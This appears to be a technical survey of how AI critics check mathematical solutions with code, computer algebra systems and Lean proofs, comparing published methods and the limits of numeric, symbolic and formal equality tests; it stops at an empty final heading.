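Llama-3.2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, checked the equations either by reasoning in text or by writing a script that compared the two sides. When it reasoned in text, it became much less accurate as the equations got longer, while a 3-billion-parameter model remained steady. Running code removed most of the small model's decline. The critic only has to copy the equation into a program, so this test isolates the benefit of evaluating a stated equation.

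For complete solutions, the model receives the question and the solution, and is prompted to write a program that verifies the solution and prints only "True" or "False". The program may use SymPy, a computer algebra system. It should keep fractions and square roots exact, and allow for rounding when it compares decimals.

In one example, half of 3x − 9 equals x + 37, and the question asks for x. The solution sets up the equation correctly, but when it doubles both sides it writes 2x + 374 instead of 2x + 74, and ends with x = 383 instead of 83. A text-only critic approved every step. It called the doubling accurate because multiplying by 2 removes the fraction, which is true but doesn't show that 374 is correct. The code critic used SymPy to solve the original equation, compared the result with 383 and printed "False". It could have taken that equation from the problem or from the solution's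 first line, since the two agree.

T1 uses the program as a filter when it chooses among several solutions to the same problem. Each solution gets the score

*f* × *r*,

where *f* is 1 if the solution passes the code check and 0 if it fails, and *r* is a score from a reward model. The model writes four programs for each solution, and one "True" is enough to pass. T1 then adds up the scores of all solutions with the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

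Suppose three solutions give the wrong answer, 1,766 pens, and the reward model scores each at 0.7, while two give the right answer, 1,776, and score 0.8 each. Without the filter, the wrong answer wins on total score, 2.1 to 1.6. If the programs reject the three wrong solutions and pass the other two, the right answer wins 1.6 to 0.

### What the filter gained

The main test was MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Llama-3.2-1B solved 27.0% of them with a single attempt. The table shows its accuracy when it wrote 64 solutions to each problem and Kang and colleagues chose among them using different methods. The written check is a text critique by a model of the same size.

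| Method of choosing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 45.8% |
| Written check | 45.4% |
| Two rounds of written checks | 46.0% |
| Process reward model | 47.4% |
| Code and written check | 50.6% |
| Code alone | 52.4% |
| Code and process reward model | 53.2% |

Adding code to the written check raised accuracy by 5.2 points, while a second round of written checks added only 0.6, so the gain came from running code, not just from checking twice. Kang and colleagues argue that both the filter and the reward model are needed, because code misses errors such as a misread problem. On MATH500, however, the filter alone did almost as well as the filter combined with a process reward model, and better than the filter combined with the written check.

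With the filter and the process reward model, the 1-billion-parameter model outperformed Llama-3.1-8B, which is eight times its size. But the larger model had only one attempt at each problem, while the smaller one's answer was chosen from up to 64. The result shows that many attempts and a good way to choose among them can make up for a model's small size, not that the smaller model is better at mathematics.

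The code filter helped most in algebra, number theory, and counting and probability. Accuracy rose at difficulty levels 2 to 4 but fell at level 5, the hardest. The small model has to turn each problem into a correct program, which may be as difficult as solving it when the problem is hard. Accuracy also fell in geometry, perhaps because small models have trouble describing figures in code.

On the easier school problems of GSM8K, the weakest model gained the most. This model, with 360 million parameters, improved from 31.4% to 39.9%, while Llama-3.2-1B improved from 71.9% to 74.6%.

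### Correct solutions that the filter rejects

The filter also rejects some correct solutions. The published results for Llama-3.2-1B imply that adding code to the written check raised the share of wrong solutions it caught from about 82% to 92%, and the share of correct solutions it rejected from about 22% to 26%. This is a good trade-off when most solutions are wrong, as they are for this model on MATH500.

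In one false alarm, the solution correctly simplified an expression to 3√3/4. The program calculated the same value but failed to match it to the solution's answer.

Once a program rejects a solution, *f* is 0 and no reward model score can reverse the rejection. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that a critic could instead weigh the program's output as part of its reasoning. Rejecting a few correct solutions does little harm when dozens of others remain, but it matters more when there is only one solution to check, because the critic then raises a false alarm.

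### The memorization argument

Kang and colleagues attribute the benefit of code to the limited memory of small models. They consider a critic judging equations of the form *a* + *b* = *c*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers below some limit *M*. With *M* choices for each of *a* and *b* and about 2*M* for *c*, there are about 2*M*³ possible equations, or two billion if *M* is 1,000. They argue that to make almost no mistakes, a critic without tools must store an amount of information that grows at least in proportion to *M*³. A critic that can run the equation as code doesn't need to store any of this information.

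The argument treats every sum as a separate fact, but the earlier experiments on addition show that models learn methods that work for many sums. The test with bare equations is also evidence against memorization. There are far too many ways to combine ten three-digit numbers for any model to have memorized them, yet the 3-billion-parameter model's performance remained steady. The smaller model more likely declined because each extra number gave it another chance to make a mistake. Kang and colleagues describe their analysis as a conceptual illustration in an idealized setting, and the evidence for T1 doesn't depend on it.

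### Recomputing from the problem

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) uses code to decide which answers a model should learn from. It builds on a method that trains a model on problems without giving it the correct answers. The model writes 64 solutions to each problem, takes the most common answer as correct, and learns to produce solutions that reach it. If that answer is wrong, the model learns to repeat the mistake more often.

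The T3RL system adds a critic that writes a program for each solution. The critic's instructions are to recompute the answer from the problem if possible, without assuming that the solution's reasoning is correct. It may use the solution as a hint about which method to try. The program has to print a result that it has calculated, and the solution passes if its answer matches that result.

Each solution the critic confirms counts as several votes, five in the best setting. Suppose 40 solutions give 1,766 pens and 24 give the correct answer, 1,776. If the critic confirms 10 of the 24 and none of the 40, the correct answer gets 10 × 5 + 14 = 64 votes and wins against 40.

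The experiments separate the effect of having a critic from the effect of running its code. The table gives the accuracy of the trained model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition. The model scored 15.8% without a critic.

| Size of the critic | Critic without running code | Critic running code | Gain from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 18.3% | 20.8% | 2.5 points |
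| 7 billion parameters | 20.0% | 21.7% | 1.7 points |

Both gains are smaller than one problem out of 30, although the main results are averages over 16 evaluations. The comparison shows what running code added, but no experiment removed only the instruction to distrust the solution.

A failure suggests why the instruction matters. When Liao and colleagues used a critic with only 0.5 billion parameters, it often failed to follow the instruction and wrote a program that printed the solution's own answer. Such a program confirms even a wrong solution. In other cases, the code didn't run. With this critic, average accuracy on three tests fell from 15.7% to 14.3%, below the level without a critic.

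Even the 1.5-billion-parameter critic judged only about 73% of solutions correctly, so T3RL gives confirmed solutions extra votes instead of discarding unconfirmed ones, as T1 does. Liao and colleagues got less reliable results when they tried something close to discarding.

The critic doesn't have to be better at mathematics than the model it checks. The 1.5-billion-parameter critic, which specializes in programming, solved only 1.7% of the AIME problems on its own. But Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached a final accuracy of 20.8% with this critic, compared with 16.7% when it critiqued itself. A critic that is allowed to use the solution as a hint can turn its method into code without having to find the method.

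Accuracy fell when the solver, rather than the critic, ran code. Liao and colleagues think this happened because the solver's programming errors mixed with its reasoning errors, and the vote among its answers amplified both.

### Code at every step

A critic can also check each step as it reads. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained process reward models to do this. The critic analyses each step in text, writes a program to verify it, reads the output and gives a verdict. It writes code even for steps that contain no calculation.

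The table shows what code adds to the 7-billion-parameter version, measured by average F1 score on ProcessBench, which requires a critic to find the first wrong step. In every row but the first, the critic checked each step eight times and combined the results.

| What the critic does before its verdict | F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.0 |
| Writes code without running it | 64.2 |
| Writes and runs code | 69.6 |
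| Reasons in text | 79.3 |
| Reasons in text and writes code without running it | 79.9 |
| Reasons in text, then writes and runs code | 80.5 |

Running the code added 5.4 points when the critic wrote no analysis in text. Once it had reasoned in text, writing and running code together added only 1.2 points, and half of that came before the code ran. (The critics in the second and third rows learned only from examples of code, while those in the last three learned from both text and code.)

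Reasoning in text contributed more to the overall score than running the code did, probably because it helps with every kind of error, including a bad choice of method. The critic can also do many of the calculations itself as it reasons, which leaves fewer for the code to correct. For a critic that had already reasoned in text and written the program, running the code made no difference on GSM8K and added 1.3 points on the hardest set of problems. ProcessBench doesn't report calculation slips separately, so code may help more with slips than these averages suggest.

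### Learning when to run code

Checking every step with code wastes effort on steps that contain nothing to calculate. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic, TIR-Judge, to decide when to run code. It scores an answer or picks the best of several, and may run up to three programs.

The training reward encourages the critic to use code sparingly. The critic gets a reward of 1 for a correct judgment if it follows the required format and any code it runs finishes without errors, 0.1 for any other correct judgment, and 0 for a wrong one. On questions about safety or general helpfulness, it gets the full reward only if it runs no code.

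To measure the effect of running code, Xu and colleagues trained another version on the same data but without the ability to run it. The version with code was consistently more accurate on reasoning and on checking whether an answer followed precise instructions. The text-only version was slightly better on chat and safety, where there is usually nothing to compute.

In one example, a user asks for a letter written in capitals with at least 40 Os. Qwen3-8B, working in text, counted 23 Os in one answer and 20 in the other, then concluded that the answer with 20 had more. TIR-Judge's program counted 58 and 60 Os and found that the second answer was not entirely in capitals.

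Xu and colleagues also let models without special training write and run code, and report that the Qwen3 models gained less than one point or got worse on average across several kinds of question. Results on mathematics were often better. The table shows how often, in percent, three models preferred the correct answer to a wrong one on MATH problems.

| Model | Side by side: no code | With code | Scored separately: no code | With code |
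|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 83.1 | 83.3 | 83.1 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.2 | 85.2 | 64.2 | 72.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.5 | 87.5 | 79.5 | 86.0 |

When Qwen3-8B scored answers separately, using code raised its accuracy by 8.2 points on mathematics but lowered it from 57.4% to 34.0% on instruction-following. The model could use code for mathematics but needed training to use it well on other tasks.

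The critic in *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) checks a solution in two passes. One pass follows the solution from the problem to the answer, and the other works back from the answer to see whether it satisfies the problem. In each pass, the critic plans what to check, then carries out the checks, and can run Python up to three times.

With a 4-billion-parameter critic choosing among 128 solutions, code raised accuracy from 77.4% to 79.0% on MATH500 and from 55.1% to 57.4% on problems from Gaokao, the Chinese university entrance exam. The gain on MATH500 is modest, since code added only 0.2 points with 64 solutions and 0.6 with 32. The two-pass design and its training made a larger difference, as the critic without code still scored 5.0 points higher on MATH500 than the same base model without that design and training.

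The critic ran code slightly more often when its verdict was correct, averaging 1.60 times compared with 1.34 when it was wrong. It ran no code in at least half of the cases with a wrong verdict. Running code may have prevented some errors, but the critic may also have had more trouble with problems that are hard to check with code. About one run in ten ended in a Python error.

### Judging a program without running it

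In science, running the code can be slow. A biology solution may search a protein database on a remote server, which can take minutes. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sci-PRM*, therefore trained a critic to judge such steps without running anything. It reads the code and output already in the solution and estimates whether the solver chose the right tool, called it correctly and interpreted the result properly.

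The untrained base model was right on 51% of steps with tool calls in a set of questions about molecules and proteins. With code, it was right on 86% (the paper elsewhere gives 81%), but a query took 283 seconds on average. Sci-PRM was right on 76% and took 0.76 seconds.

Running code therefore added 30 to 35 points here, far more than in the mathematical tests, probably because these steps depend on information that the critic can't work out in text. For example, it can't search a protein database by reasoning in text, although it can multiply 37 by 48 that way.

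Sci-PRM recovered much of this gain through training, but it was still unreliable. Across all domains in the main test, its F1 score was 0.56 on steps with tool calls and 0.83 on other steps. GPT-5-Mini had a similar gap (0.53 and 0.83). A critic that only reads code has the same difficulty as one that only reads arithmetic, because a plausible program can still give the wrong result.

### What code checks cost

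For ordinary mathematics, checking a solution with code takes fewer tokens than checking it in text. In T1, the model used an average of 574 tokens to write a solution, 4,431 to check it in text and 611 to check it with code. The totals for checking appear to cover eight written checks and four programs per solution. If so, each written check takes about 550 tokens, more than three times the roughly 150 for each program.

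T1 uses code in addition to the written check, which adds about 14% to the compute needed for checking. Kang and colleagues accounted for this in their comparison and still found an advantage to adding code, especially when there were many solutions to choose from. A process reward model that gives scores without writing any text uses much less compute, so adding code roughly doubles the total. With only a few solutions, the process reward model did better alone for the same amount of compute.

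Running the programs takes little time if they don't depend on outside services. In T3RL, each one took about 49 milliseconds, and all of them together took less than 1% of the training time. The critic's writing added more computation, raising the number of tokens per training step from 365,000 to 586,000 with 64 solutions per problem. But T3RL needed fewer solutions with code checks. With 16 per problem, it used 147,000 tokens per step and reached 20.0% on AIME, compared with 15.8% for the original method with 64.

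A critic uses more tokens and time when it alternates between reasoning and code over many turns. The critic in AgentV-RL used an average of 8,349 tokens and 323 seconds per solution, compared with 2,560 tokens and 119 seconds for the base model. It ran only 1.6 programs on average, so most of the increase came from planning and reasoning in two passes. TIR-Judge took no longer than text-only critics, partly because its training favoured short checks with few programs.

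### Whether stronger critics still benefit

Most of the evidence suggests that code helps less as critics get better at calculating in text. In T1, Kang and colleagues increased the size of the written critic from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters but kept the 1-billion-parameter model that wrote the code. The advantage of adding code shrank but didn't disappear, and the smallest written critic with code still did better than the largest without it. GenPRM fits this pattern, since code added much less once the critic had reasoned in text. In T3RL, the gain was also smaller with the larger critic, but a difference of 0.8 points on 30 problems is weak evidence.

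In the TIR-Judge results, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Flash gained more from code than the smaller Qwen3 models did without special training. In side-by-side comparisons of answers, code raised Gemini's average accuracy across five kinds of question from 74.8% to 78.0%, but raised Qwen3-8B's only from 65.5% to 65.7%. A stronger critic makes fewer errors for code to correct, but it also writes better programs and is better at deciding when to use them. The 0.5-billion-parameter critic in T3RL was too weak to benefit from code at all.

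How much code helps probably depends on the calculation as much as on the critic. A strong model can multiply two-digit numbers in text almost without error, so a program adds little. Code should remain useful even to much stronger critics for long calculations with large numbers, where each step is another chance for error. None of these studies tests this directly. Only T1 varies the difficulty of the arithmetic and the strength of the critic together, and only for models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The studies also don't measure how much code helps the leading models of late 2026.

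## How a program decides that two expressions are equal

A program can easily compare 37 × 48 with 1,766, because both sides are whole numbers. An algebra step such as (x − 3)² = x² − 6x − 9 is correct only if the two expressions are equal for every value of x, and no program can try every value. A critic with tools can try a few numbers, simplify the difference between the two sides, compare decimals, or look for a formal proof of the step. These methods differ in how much a pass or a failure proves.

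### Trying numbers

At x = 1, (x − 3)² is 4 and x² − 6x − 9 is −14, so the step is wrong. One mismatch proves this if the program calculates exactly. Any other value of x would also work, because the two sides always differ by 18.

Some errors don't show up at every value. If a solution writes (x − 3)² = x² + 9, the two sides differ by 6x, so a check at x = 0 misses the error. The equation x³ + 11x = 6x² + 6 is true at x = 1, 2 and 3 and false everywhere else. A critic that tried only 1, 2 and 3 because they are easy to work with would accept it as an identity.

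Choosing the numbers at random makes such accidents unlikely, and a result called the Schwartz–Zippel lemma gives a limit on how often they happen. Let P be the difference between the two sides, and suppose that P is a polynomial of degree d that is not zero everywhere. If a program picks a value for each variable independently and at random from a finite set S, then

Pr[P = 0] ≤ d / |S|,

where |S| is the number of values in the set. The degree is the highest total power in any term, so x²y has degree 3. With one variable, the reason is that a polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, so at most d of the values in S can make it zero. The lemma extends this to any number of variables.

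If d is 3 and S contains the whole numbers from 1 to 100, a false identity has at most a 3% chance of passing one trial. The cubic equation above reaches this limit because it passes at exactly three of the 100 values. Two independent trials reduce the limit to 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.09%. A critic can also use a larger set, such as one with a million values, which reduces the limit for a single trial to 0.0003%.

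Trying numbers can also take much less computation than doing the algebra. A product of 20 brackets, each the sum of two different variables, expands to 2²⁰ terms, or more than a million. Evaluating the product at one point takes only 20 additions and 19 multiplications.

The lemma covers only polynomials. The function sin(πx) is zero at every whole number, so the false claim sin(πx) = 0 would pass any number of trials with whole numbers. Trials with fractions would show that the claim is false, but the lemma doesn't give the number of trials needed.

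Matrix multiplication has a similar shortcut, called Freivalds' algorithm. Suppose a solution claims that multiplying matrices A and B gives C. The program picks a column r of random 0s and 1s, and compares A(Br) with Cr. It never calculates AB. For example, take

```
A = [1 2]    B = [5 6]    C = [19 22]
    [3 4]        [7 8]        [43 40]
```

The last entry of C should be 50. If r is (0, 1), then Br is (6, 8) and A(Br) is (22, 50), but Cr is (22, 40), so the product is wrong. If r is (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), and the check misses the error.

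A wrong product has at most a one-half chance of passing each trial, so its chance of passing all 20 trials is less than one in a million. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns by the usual method takes a billion multiplications, while 20 trials take about 60 million.

### Simplifying the difference

A computer algebra system can test an identity without choosing numbers by subtracting one side from the other and simplifying the result. In SymPy, `simplify((x - 3)**2 - (x**2 - 6*x - 9))` gives 18, so the two expressions are not equal. With +9 in place of -9, the result is 0, so they are equal for every x. This always gives an answer for polynomials, because the program can multiply everything out and collect matching terms.

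According to SymPy's tutorial, the `==` operator tests whether two expressions have exactly the same form. It returns False for (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1, because one is a power and the other is a sum of three terms. A critic that compares two formulas with `==` can therefore reject a correct step. The code filter T1 raised its false alarm over 3√3/4 in a similar way.

Beyond polynomials, simplification can get stuck. Johansson (2020), in *Calcium*, gives an example that needs only logarithms and square roots:

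log(√2 + √3) / log(5 + 2√6) = 1/2.

This is true because (√2 + √3)² = 5 + 2√6, but SymPy failed to simplify the left-hand side to 1/2. The version of SymPy dates from 2020 or earlier. A newer one might succeed, but no improvement can remove the problem entirely.

### Richardson's theorem

Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no program can recognize zero in every case. MathWorld's *Richardson's Theorem* states the result for the class of expressions built from

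- the rational numbers, π and ln 2,
- the variable x,
- addition, multiplication and composition (putting one expression inside another), and
- the sine, exponential and absolute value functions.

No algorithm can take any expression E in this class and always determine correctly, in finite time, whether E is zero for every x. The problem is therefore called undecidable.

Sine makes the problem hard because sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number. Expressions with sines can therefore encode questions about whether an equation has whole-number solutions, and mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can answer all such questions.

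Including the absolute value in the theorem was somewhat controversial at the time, according to *Symbolic Mathematical Computation 1965–1975* (2025). Without it, the theorem shows only that no program can always decide whether an expression is ever negative. But a function f equals |f| exactly when f is never negative, as *Undecidable problems* (2012) points out, so adding the absolute value turns that question into a test of equality. A critic can't avoid the absolute value by leaving out the symbol, because √(x²) is the same function.

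A program may still be able to check a particular step despite the theorem. Most steps in school algebra contain only polynomials and fractions, and a program can always decide whether two such expressions are equal. The theorem also concerns functions of x, not single numbers. *What is a closed-form number?* describes a procedure by Richardson for numbers built from exponentials, logarithms and roots. The procedure is always correct if it finishes, and it more or less solves the problem in practice.

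Even for single numbers, proving that two are different is easier than proving that they are equal. If they differ, a program that calculates more and more digits will eventually find a digit that doesn't match. If they are equal, the digits will agree however far the program goes, but no number of matching digits proves that they are equal. The program has to prove the equality algebraically.

### What to do with "unknown"

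Johansson's software, Calcium, handles this by allowing a third answer, Unknown. To test whether a number is zero, it first tries to reduce the number to zero using algebraic relations it has already proved. If that works, it returns True. Otherwise it calculates a small range that certainly contains the number. If the range excludes zero, it returns False. If the range includes zero, it looks for new relations it can prove, increases the precision and tries again. If it reaches its limit without an answer, it returns Unknown.

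Brown University's *SymPy's Architecture* describes how SymPy's logic uses True, False and None. The equality test in Wolfram's software leaves an equation as it stands when it can't decide. Meurer, in *Mathematical equality of objects or expression in SymPy*, explains that an equality test must either allow an undecided answer or accept that "True" may sometimes be wrong. SymPy's `equals` method accepts that risk, since it relies on random numbers, which can't prove that two expressions are equal.

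A critic can easily miss that a result is undecided. If the program prints `simplify(a - b) == 0` and `simplify` fails to fully reduce the difference, the output is False. The critic will probably conclude that the step is wrong, although the program has only failed to show that it is right. A filter like T1, whose programs may print only "True" or "False", cannot report an undecided result.

A better program would report an error only when it has found a value at which the two sides differ. If simplification fails, it can evaluate both sides at random values with high precision. If they clearly differ at any value, the step is wrong. If they agree at dozens of varied values, the step is probably right, and the critic can pass it while recording that it has no proof. If the program can't evaluate the expressions at all, the critic should report that it could not check the step and either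 work it out in text or leave it to a person.

### Comparing decimals

Many steps end in a rounded number, so the two sides of an equation should differ slightly. Computers also round the numbers they store. In Python, `0.1 + 0.2 == 0.3` is False because the computer stores all three numbers with tiny errors. Programs therefore usually treat two decimals as equal if their difference is smaller than a set *tolerance*. Wolfram's test ignores differences in the last seven binary digits, so about 14 decimal digits must still agree.

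Numbers in written solutions are rounded far more coarsely, and a tolerance wide enough to accept that rounding can also accept an error. The wrong answer of 1,766 pens is less than 0.6% below the right one, 1,776, so a critic that allowed a difference of 1% would pass it. No tolerance is needed when both numbers are whole, as they are here.

Even a very narrow tolerance can't establish exact equality. One of Johansson's examples is e^(π√163), which is less than a trillionth below the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744. A solution that equated the two would be wrong, but a check with almost any tolerance would accept it.

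In *CoSineVerifier*, Feng, An and colleagues (2025) trained a model with four billion parameters to compare a solution's final answer with a reference answer. The model can use a Python interpreter and a tool that converts units, but it doesn't check the solution's steps. Under its instructions, two answers are equal if they match after simplification or after rounding to two decimal places, so 2.909 matches 32/11. If it is unclear whether two formulas are equivalent, the model should substitute several numbers into both.

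The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on three test sets. The model in the second row is from the same project and is the same size, but it gives a verdict immediately, without tools or written reasoning.

| Model | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | SCI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSineVerifier with tools | 96.6 | 91.9 | 89.7 |
| CoSineVerifier without tools | 95.7 | 85.4 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 94.7 | 84.1 | 82.4 |
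| o3 | 96.1 | 88.7 | 87.5 |

The small model with tools did better than o3, a much stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, and used fewer than half as many tokens. Its advantage over the version without tools was largest on the harder sets. Feng and colleagues didn't test the same trained model with its tools switched off, so some of that advantage may come from the written reasoning or from differences in training. The model also needed training to use its tools well. When it called a tool, its verdict was right 76.9% of the time before reinforcement learning and 90.0% afterwards.

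Comparing final answers can miss an error, as one example shows. A block slides down a movable wedge, and the task is to find how long it takes. The solution gives 8√(5 + 2.5√3)/5 seconds, while the reference answer is √(1604(2 + √3)/505). The two formulas are hard to compare by eye. The model's program evaluated them as 4.887 and 3.443, and the model correctly rejected the answer.

The solution contains two errors. The first is in the setup, which omits the effect of the wedge's acceleration on the block and leads to √(8/(5 − 2.5√3)), or about 3.456. The second is a slip in rearranging this formula, which changes its value to 4.887. A critic that evaluated both sides of the last step would have found the slip without a reference answer.

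But if the solution had stopped at 3.456, its acceptance would have depended on the tolerance. The wedge is 100 times as heavy as the block, so ignoring the wedge's acceleration changes the answer by only about 0.4%. A 1% tolerance would accept the result despite the setup error, while rounding to two decimal places would reject it because 3.46 does not equal 3.44.

Rounding to a fixed number of decimal places allows larger relative errors in small numbers than in large ones. To two places, 0.004 and 0.001 both round to 0.00 and are treated as equal, although one is four times the other. A limit on the relative difference avoids this, but it needs a separate rule for answers that are exactly zero.

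Unit conversion can also cause errors, because the critic has to copy the quantity into the conversion tool. In another of Feng and colleagues' examples, the answer is −7.00 kilojoules per mole and the reference is 5.48 × 10²² electronvolts per mole. The critic left out the minus sign and converted 7.00, which gave 4.37 × 10²². It still correctly rejected the answer, because this value differs from the reference. If the answer had been −8.78 kilojoules per mole, the same mistake would have made it appear to match the reference.

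The instructions also tell the model to accept an answer with no unit, such as 16 for 16 km. This is reasonable when the question already specifies kilometres. A critic that checks steps should be stricter, because a missing unit in one line can lead to a wrong conversion in the next.

### Proving a step in Lean

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a form that a computer can check. If Lean accepts a proof, the statement follows from its assumptions, with no tolerance or random trials. It is hard to turn a sentence of a solution into the right statement and then find a proof.

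*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses Lean to check each step of a solution. GPT-4o reads the problem and the solution so far, then writes a Lean statement that would justify the new step. Usually the earlier result is the assumption and the new result is the conclusion. Another model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, tries up to 16 times to prove the statement, and Lean checks the proofs.

In one example, a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and a solution step gives the original price as $36. The Lean statement assumes that the sale price is 14.40 and equals 0.4 times the original price, and concludes that the original price is 36, which a short proof confirms. The instructions require GPT-4o to formalize every numerical operation, however simple, but let it skip steps that only repeat or summarize.

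Each step ends in one of four states: it needed no check, the system failed to formalize it, the system formalized it but found no proof, or the system proved it. Liu and colleagues applied the method to 43,652 steps that Llama 3.1 had written for problems from the MATH collection. The system produced valid Lean statements for 30,809 steps, or about 71% (the paper reports 72.2%, which doesn't match its counts). It proved 25,017 of those statements (81%), or 57% of all steps. Few of the statements were about geometry, which can be hard to express in Lean, and the system proved the smallest share of those, 72%.

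A missing proof is weak evidence of an error. The step may be wrong, but GPT-4o may also have written a false statement for a correct step, or the prover may have given up too early. Steps with a proof came from solutions with a correct final answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 40.4% for steps whose proof failed. (A solution can also contain many correct steps and still go wrong in one of them, which narrows the gap.)

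Because the states are unreliable, Safe doesn't reject a solution for one failed proof. A small neural network turns the sequence of states into a score, which Safe combines with a process reward model's score. Choosing among five Llama 3.1 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, Safe reached 60.0% accuracy, compared with 58.1% for the process reward model alone and 55.1% for the Lean-based score alone. The gain is modest for a method that needs about four to eight times as many model queries as a process reward model. Provers have improved a lot since then, so a current system would probably prove more steps.

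A successful proof can also mislead if it proves something other than the claim in the solution. GPT-4o-mini rated 18.6% of Safe's valid statements as poor matches for their steps. In Lean, 3 − 5 is 0 for natural numbers and −2 for integers, so choosing the wrong number type can make a false step provable. *LeanSide* (2026) describes the general problem as one of *faithfulness*, meaning whether the formal proof preserves the content and organization of the informal reasoning.

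*AIProver* (2026), a system for formalizing mathematical research, settles the number types and the meaning of words such as "positive" and "nonzero" before writing the Lean statement. Afterwards, a model translates the Lean back into plain English without looking at the original text, then compares the translation with the original. For the final check, a fresh model that has seen only the Lean file can do the translation. This is the same precaution as hiding a solution's result from the critic that recomputes it.

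### Conditions that the test leaves out

A program can correctly answer the question it was given and still approve a wrong step. This often happens because an algebraic rule holds only under a condition that nobody wrote down.

The equation √(x²) = x is true for every positive x, but at x = −3 the left side is 3 and the right side is −3. If a critic draws its test values from 1 to 100, the equation will pass every time. The Schwartz–Zippel bound does not apply, because √(x²) is not a polynomial, and its difference from x is zero at every positive number without being zero everywhere. Any negative test value would reveal the error.

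Computer algebra has the same weakness if the critic gives it the wrong assumption. *SymPy's Architecture* shows that SymPy simplifies √(x²) to x when the program declares x positive. That is correct if x is a number of pens. But a critic may add the declaration just to make an expression simplify, and SymPy will then confirm a step that is wrong when x is negative.

Dividing by a variable can lose a solution. Suppose a derivation divides both sides of x² = 5x by x and concludes that x = 5. The simplifications x²/x = x and 5x/x = 5 are correct when x is not zero, and SymPy would carry them out. Substituting 5 into the original equation gives 25 = 25. Every line passes its check, but the derivation omits x = 0, which also solves the original equation.

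Testing random numbers will rarely catch the error of dividing x² = 5x by x to get x = 5. The two equations should be true for the same values of x, but they differ at x = 0, which a random choice from a large set will rarely include. At any other value the test finds no difference. At x = 7, for example, both equations are false. A critic can find the error by solving both equations and comparing all the solutions, which are 0 and 5 before the division and only 5 after it. It can also look for divisions by an expression that could be zero and treat the zero case separately.

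The opposite mistake adds a solution. Squaring both sides of √x = x − 2 gives x = (x − 2)², which is true at x = 1 and x = 4. Only 4 solves the original equation, because at x = 1 the left side is 1 and the right side is −1. Substituting each answer into the original equation catches this error.

A Lean statement can distinguish the two cases if its implication runs in the right direction. No proof exists that x² = 5x implies x = 5, because x = 0 is a counterexample. Safe usually states that the earlier line implies the new one, so it can expose a lost solution. It can't expose an added one, because any x satisfying √x = x − 2 must indeed be 1 or 4, even though 1 is not a solution. To catch an added solution, the statement must be that the earlier line holds if and only if the new one does.

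In Liu and colleagues' example of this stronger form, a sum of absolute values is zero if and only if x + 4 = 0, and Lean checks both directions. They argue that such claims are hard to express in an ordinary programming language. But translation can still hide a missing condition. If the model that writes the Lean statement assumes x ≠ 0 to justify dividing by x, Lean can prove the step from x² = 5x to x = 5, and the lost solution, x = 0, goes unnoticed.

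Some prompts, including CoSineVerifier's, instruct the model to ignore the *domain* of the expressions it compares, which is the set of values for which they are valid. CoSineVerifier would presumably accept x + 3 as equal to (x² − 9)/(x − 3), although the fraction is undefined at x = 3. This may be reasonable for marking a final answer, but a later step that substitutes x = 3 would go wrong.

### Errors in the software

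Computer algebra systems also have bugs. In 2014, Durán, Pérez and Varona reported that Mathematica gave wrong determinants for certain matrices of very large whole numbers. Such a bug is more dangerous than an "unknown" because the program gives the critic a definite answer with no sign that it is wrong.

The result can also depend on the critic's software version. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron*, used SymPy to mark mathematical answers during training. They specify SymPy 1.12 and version 4.11.1 of a package that reads formulas, and call this combination crucial for judging symbolic equivalence accurately. Checking 1,024 answers took about 3.9 seconds with 64 parallel processes, so there would have been time for a second check by a different method.

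For whole-number results, that second check can be casting out nines. It works for determinants because calculating them requires only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so a program can replace every entry of the matrix with its remainder after division by nine. Repeating the check with a large prime number in place of nine makes a wrong determinant much less likely to pass by chance.

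## Errors that survive recomputation

A critic can redo every calculation in a solution correctly and still approve a wrong answer. Recomputation tests whether a result follows from a given expression, program or definition. If the expression, program or definition is itself wrong, recomputing from it gives the same result. Recomputation also can't check steps that contain nothing to recompute.

No published study appears to classify by cause the errors that tool-augmented critics miss. The closest evidence comes from models that solve problems with code, programs that test other programs, and audits of formal proofs.

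### A wrong setup, correctly evaluated

Suppose a shop buys 37 boxes of 48 pens and returns five. It keeps 32 × 48 = 1,536 pens. A solution that overlooks the returned boxes calculates 37 × 48 = 1,776. A critic that recomputes 37 × 48 will confirm the result, whether it works in text, runs Python or proves the product in Lean.

As tools remove slips, setup errors and other mistakes of reasoning make up a larger share of the remaining errors. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) reports that when models solving competition problems could run code, their errors shifted from arithmetic towards faulty logic, unsupported assumptions and unworkable strategies. This shift doesn't necessarily mean that the models reasoned worse. If a model makes 40 slips and 60 other errors, and code prevents 30 of the slips, the other errors rise from 60% to 86% of the total although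 their number stays the same.

Re-solving the problem can expose this error. Working backwards from the answer can too, because 1,776 pens fill 37 boxes and the shop has only 32 left. A quicker check is to list the facts in the problem and find where the solution uses each one. The five returned boxes appear nowhere in 37 × 48. This check raises false alarms when a problem includes irrelevant facts, and it misses solutions that use a fact wrongly, such as by adding the five boxes instead of subtracting them.

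### A misreading that solver and critic share

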